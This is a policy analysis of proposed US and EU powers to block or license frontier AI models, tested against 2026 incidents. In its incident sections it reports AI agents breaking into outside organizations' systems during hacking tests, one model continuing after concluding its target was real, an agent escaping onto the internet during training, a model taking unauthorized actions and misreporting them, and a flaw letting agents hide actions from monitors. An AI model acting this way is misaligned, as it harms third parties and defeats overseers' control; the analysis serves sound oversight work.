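CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of October 16 on Anthropic's draft bill. The draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, so a model that was good at designing nerve agents, which are chemical weapons, might not qualify. The department would first have to persuade a judge, which would protect companies from an administration with a grudge. This needn't be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day, but the judge would have to evaluate disputed technical evidence in a hurry.

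The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending development, deployment or internal use. If the judge's power covers only release and use, as the CNA account suggests, no federal authority could halt a dangerous training run. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic, which wrote the draft, is one of the companies it would regulate.

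The Senate proposal is much less settled. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, writes that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. A company could challenge a decision in federal court. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the proposal. In September they were still discussing how much power the government should have and had published no text.

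The AI Kill Switch Act's main requirement is that developers keep the ability to shut their systems down. Homeland Security could order a shutdown in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the bill might not cover it unless officials treated it as a new version of an older system.

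None of these proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. She published an outline on November 19 that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had released no new text when Broadband Breakfast wrote about it a week later. Lieu wanted his bill passed before this Congress ends. The Senate talks will have to change in January, when Thune and Cruz will no longer be in the majority.

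### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The European Union already has a blocking power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce.

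The test is looser than in the American bills. The Commission can require safety measures if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. For a restriction or recall, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires the measure to be proportionate. The company can challenge it in the EU's courts, but would normally have to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspended the decision.

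The Commission should also learn about large models early, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that a model will meet it, which may be before training ends. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model itself. Release doesn't require the Commission's approval, so a provider that has met its other duties can launch before officials finish their review. The Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market, so it generally wouldn't cover a developer that used a model only inside its own American offices.

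### The June export controls on two Anthropic models

The US government halted two models in June 2026 without any of these new powers. Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on June 12 because of export controls, according to Anthropic's account in The News International. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access resumed on July 1.

The Commerce Department justified the restriction by citing national security and the reported jailbreak, but accounts differ on its scope. CNA writes that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, while earlier reports described an order against foreign access only. Both may be right, because export rules often cover foreign nationals inside the United States. If this order did, Anthropic would have had to check whether each user in the country was American, and taking the models offline for everybody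 was probably the only quick way to comply.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. Officials can impose that requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. The act exempts most of these decisions from ordinary judicial review. An export license is a form of pre-approval, but the requirement works as a stop order when the department imposes it on a product already in use.

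The law less clearly applies to a chatbot. A foreign customer who uses a model on an American company's servers never receives a copy of it, and Commerce had traditionally distinguished such remote use from exporting the software. If the June order rested on ordinary export rules, Anthropic could have argued that it was not exporting anything.

The proposed laws would restrict this kind of improvisation. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict a model by citing another reason, such as keeping a technology away from a rival government. Anthropic's draft would apparently restrict other agencies' powers further, which is understandable because the company had just lost two products for nearly three weeks.

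### Prior restraint and the First Amendment

American courts are extremely suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech before it happens. An approval requirement for AI models might be a prior restraint, but a stop order might be one too. Court injunctions can be prior restraints, and in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down one that had shut down a newspaper. Congress therefore can't avoid the constitutional problem merely by choosing stop orders instead of an approval requirement.

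The closest precedent for model weights is a case about encryption. In the 1990s, export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the rules were a prior restraint because they gave officials nearly unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no meaningful court review.

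*Bernstein* is a weak precedent for giving model weights the same protection, although advocates of open models can argue that researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never happened. The panel had also stressed that its ruling was narrow and concerned source code, which people write and read. People don't read model weights to learn what a researcher thinks.

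In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs contained speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A government that blocked the release of weights would make the same argument about a model that can break into computer networks.

If courts treat model approval as censorship, the procedure matters a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a man had shown a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a state could require films to be submitted in advance only with three safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove the film is unprotected, any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

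An approval system modeled on the FDA would fail this test badly, because the developer would have to prove its case and officials could take as long as they liked. Anthropic's draft comes closest to passing, since the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. The FRONTIER Act is in between. Its orders have short time limits, but the secretary can issue them without a judge's approval, the company has to sue to challenge them, and the court has to defer to the secretary's judgment.

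Courts might not apply *Freedman*. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court didn't require those safeguards for a park permit, because officials weren't judging what anyone would say there. The government could argue that testing a model for hacking skill likewise doesn't involve judging its message. Developers would answer that much of what a chatbot can do is tell people things, including how to make a nerve agent, so testing those abilities means judging what it says.

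Even then, the government might win if the danger were serious enough. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, citing the risk of nuclear war. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on his decision.

The answer probably also depends on what the permission is for. A ban on publishing weights without approval is the most vulnerable to challenge, because the First Amendment protects publication most directly. Approval for selling access is harder to classify. Customers have a right to receive information, including the text a model produces, but at an early stage of a 2025 case about a Character.AI chatbot, a federal judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech. A regulator would almost certainly lose in court if it refused a model over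 the political opinions in its output, but it would have a much better chance if it refused one because it could attack a power grid.

A training permit looks more like ordinary industrial regulation, since a company can run 100,000 chips for months without communicating anything to anyone. Developers could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated creating information, as well as distributing it, as speech. The government would reply that it was regulating a dangerous process, and its case would be stronger if permits depended on security and containment instead of on what the model might output. Rules for internal use are similarly defensible when the company uses the model as a tool.

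Courts could uphold or strike down a license for the whole company. Conditions about guards, passwords and incident reports resemble the rules for any hazardous business. But the Supreme Court distrusts laws that single out a few speakers. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a handful of large newspapers, and challengers might compare that tax to a spending threshold that covered only five to ten AI companies. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether model weights or a model's output are speech, so all of these predictions are uncertain.

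### When a blocking power works like pre-approval

A company that knows the government can block its model may prefer to ask for approval first. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day would encourage this, and so did OpenAI's decision in June to delay and change GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A blocking power can therefore amount to pre-approval in practice, but only if officials learn about the model in time and can act before its release.

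The FRONTIER Act would often leave officials too little time to block a model before its release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill, a developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when it deploys the model. A developer could therefore publish the report and the weights at the same time. The secretary could still cut off access afterward if the model ran only on the company's servers, but if the weights were public, thousands of people might already have copies.

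Officials would know more about the largest companies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, who could access its records at any time. The verifier would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours of determining that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If it gave that warning a week before release, the secretary could stop the launch. A smaller frontier developer wouldn't have to hire a verifier, and even a good verifier might not reach a conclusion until after the launch.

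Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that most of the reporting triggers don't require any harm, so a developer would probably have to report a model that broke out of its testing environment. But to issue an order, the secretary would still need to find a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and an escape that harmed nobody might not be enough evidence.

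Congress could narrow the gap by adding a waiting period, such as the 30-day review in the American AI Security Act. Officials would then have the time and information to block a release, but if they were still unsure on the last day, the developer could release the model.

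## Which permissions would have covered the 2026 incidents

Four incidents from 2026 show where prior permission might have helped. In two of them, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into other organizations' systems during safety tests. A third happened during training, and in the fourth a developer decided not to release a finished model. No American law required a license, a training permit or model approval for this work. The table assumes that Congress had already required all three, with permits only for large training runs.

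| Incident | Stage of work | Did the developer release the model? | Permissions it would already have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Testing | Not the main one, but it sells a version of the other | License, training permits and perhaps approval of the second model |
| Anthropic models break into three organizations, from April | Testing with an outside partner | Two of the three | License, training permits and approval of any model already on sale |
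| An OpenAI agent gets onto the internet, September 20 | Training | No | License and training permit |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Final tests | No | License and training permit, with approval still to come |

Four cases from two companies are too few to show how often such incidents happen. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not "establish an industry pattern". Most of the evidence also comes from the developers themselves, so a company that never looked for problems would seem safer than one that looked and reported what it found. By October 23 OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the well-documented cases are a small sample and may not be typical.

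### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for AI developers. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got into its production systems and copied some private data, including four code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part.

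A law that required approval only before release would never have applied to the main model. Approval of GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't have helped much either, because OpenAI had deliberately left the customer version's safeguards out of the version in the test.

A license would have applied throughout, but a general duty to maintain good security might have changed nothing, because OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and thought it was sound. A more specific condition could have required OpenAI to monitor every test of a model with strong hacking skills. It already used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring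 with hindsight.

OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Requiring them would have made the test safer, but it would also have revealed less about what a thief could do with the model, a drawback that monitoring doesn't have.

The license could also have required OpenAI to report early problems and stop work. In late May, staff noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, a security alert on June 27 led responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised them not to worry about stopping it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found a much more serious compromise. They made repairs and allowed hacking tests to resume on July 7, four days before the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face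 breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Under a 30-day deadline like NIH's, OpenAI would have had to report the May episode by late June, before the break-in. But the staff who saw the problem would have had to recognize it as reportable, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp its significance. An official who received the June alert might also have agreed with the on-call staff that the test could continue.

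A stricter license could have required OpenAI to stop after any unauthorized internet access and wait for the regulator's consent to resume. That condition would probably have prevented the break-in if OpenAI had obeyed it. But it is easy to choose in hindsight, and nobody can show that a regulator would have written it beforehand or enforced it over what looked like a minor lapse.

A training permit would have helped only if its terms still applied when the model moved into testing. But the problem had started in training. OpenAI found that during one run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have, and training reinforced this behavior. A regulator that reviewed checkpoints for bad behavior as well as dangerous abilities might have noticed the trend.

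Without a duty to report problems, officials wouldn't have known in time. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on July 20. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, so the government heard about the break-in from the victim before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

### Anthropic's tests with an outside partner

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. At one organization, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, malicious software that a model wrote ran on 15 real systems.

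The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline and in a simulation. One of the three, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after reaching the same conclusion.

Model approval wouldn't have governed these tests, even for the two models that customers eventually got. It would have covered the versions sold with safeguards, and the tests used versions without them. The export restriction that the Commerce Department imposed on Mythos 5 in June applied to foreign access, not to how Anthropic tested the model.

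A training permit would normally have covered Anthropic's training runs but not another company's test machines. A license would have covered the tests only if its conditions extended to contractors. An AI regulator could require testing companies to hold their own licenses, as laboratories must to receive select agents (regulated pathogens and toxins), or it could make the developer responsible for checking the testing companies.

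The useful condition would have been a simple requirement to confirm, before a series of tests, that the machines can't reach the internet, and to have somebody watch the logs while the tests run. Anthropic names both checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

A duty to report incidents wouldn't have alerted the regulator, because Anthropic didn't know about them until late July, about three months after the earliest ones. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. An inspector who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4 percent chance of picking one of the six that recorded the incidents, but would probably have found the problem in minutes by trying to open a website from one of the machines.

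Both sets of break-ins happened during the kind of testing that model approval would require. If every new model needed approval, more organizations would probably run hacking tests with the safeguards off. Government testers can make mistakes too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute said a possible contributing cause was that it had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet. An approval agency would therefore need containment rules for its own tests and those of its contractors, which might otherwise cause the kind of incident the agency was meant to prevent.

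### The September training run

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got onto the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. No harm was reported. The agent was an internal research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Release approval therefore wouldn't have covered the incident, but a training permit would have if the run was large enough to need one.

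This incident is the strongest argument for a training permit, but it also shows how a permit could fail. OpenAI had a safety case for the run. In a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it had assumed in the safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

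The first assumption was wrong, but the second was right, since the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

A regulator could have read the same safety case, found it reasonable and granted the permit. OpenAI's proposal that safety cases come before further reinforcement learning has the same weakness unless somebody tests the assumptions in those cases. The permit could have required outside experts to attack the network restrictions before training began. It could also have required a shutdown rehearsal, like the emergency rehearsals at select agent laboratories. A rehearsal might have revealed the faulty automatic stop and the staff's confusion.

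OpenAI ran such a test afterward, when it paused work on its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it fixed before it resumed training on October 1. The pause lasted less than two weeks, so a similar test before the run would not necessarily have caused a long delay.

No regulator could realistically have learned of the problem and ordered a halt within two and a half hours. OpenAI published its account on September 25. For incidents this fast, a permit has to rely mainly on ensuring, before the run starts, that the developer can stop it.

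OpenAI had announced a relevant rule only a month earlier. According to Fortune (2026), staff had to pause the training run immediately if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. OpenAI later described this as the procedure for the most severe alerts. If the rule applied on September 20, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. A company can choose to overlook a breach of its own rule. If the rule were a permit condition, a regulator could revoke the permit, but only if it found out about the violation and was willing to act on it.

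### The model OpenAI kept back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, but shelved it after internal tests. The model sometimes did things users hadn't authorized, without asking them first, and didn't always report accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

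Model approval is well suited to a problem like this. Testers can give the old and new models the same tasks, then compare what each did with what it told the user. Officials could have had the results before any customer used the new model. A license would have let them check that OpenAI had a testing program, but not whether this model was honest. They couldn't have learned that from the forecasts in a permit application either, since scaling laws don't predict honesty.

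A regulator would still have needed a standard for approving models. Mint reports that the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior. If the regulator refused any model with a worse safety score than its predecessor, it might keep out one that was better overall. If it instead weighed everything together, it would have more discretion, and developers would have more to dispute.

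OpenAI also made its decision without any legal requirement. The case is therefore good evidence that testing a finished model can reveal this kind of problem, but much weaker evidence that the government needed to run the tests. Legal approval would matter more if a developer saw the same results and wanted to release the model anyway.

Rai reports that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was never going to be released, so it never had to meet that standard. A law could require a similar review before a developer gives an internal model powerful tools or enters it in a hacking test. Since July, OpenAI has built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure, and officials could use something like it. They would have to run it in a very secure environment, because a model that failed would try to attack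 whatever it could reach.

### Whether the companies' own response was enough

A defender of the current system can argue that the developers acted quickly and at their own expense. By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model behind the break-in. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI said its new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts and notified the affected organizations four days later.

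The companies also had business reasons to be careful. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too, and that the two rivals, both reportedly preparing to go public, seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously. A permit office could hardly have moved faster, and it would also have delayed safe runs. After its review, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter monitoring, better controls on testing and more work on its models' behavior could overcome this type of risk.

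But the pauses in July and August came after the damage, and disclosure was selective. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers and left about 17,000 posts on it. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026), although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then promised a framework for reporting such behavior. Altman later said that OpenAI would be as transparent as it could about incidents but would let other companies decide whether to disclose flaws its agents had found in their systems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. That exception is reasonable, but OpenAI would still decide what else to publish.

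OpenAI also set the limits of the outside review of the Hugging Face break-in. Reviewers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, which left out the warnings in May and June. OpenAI could also redact the report, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

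In October METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

These gaps are a strong argument for mandatory incident reports and for investigations whose scope the developer can't choose. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports. The gaps are a weaker argument for pre-approval, because Congress could require reports and investigations without making anyone wait for permission. A license or permit would also let regulators demand proof beforehand, such as a check of Irregular's machines in April or an attempt to break through OpenAI's network restrictions before the September run.

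Even a well-written condition about containment might not be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Officials would also need evidence about how a model behaves when it can't complete a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July hacking test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. A regulator could require the developer to show, before it runs such a test, that the model will give up on an impossible task.
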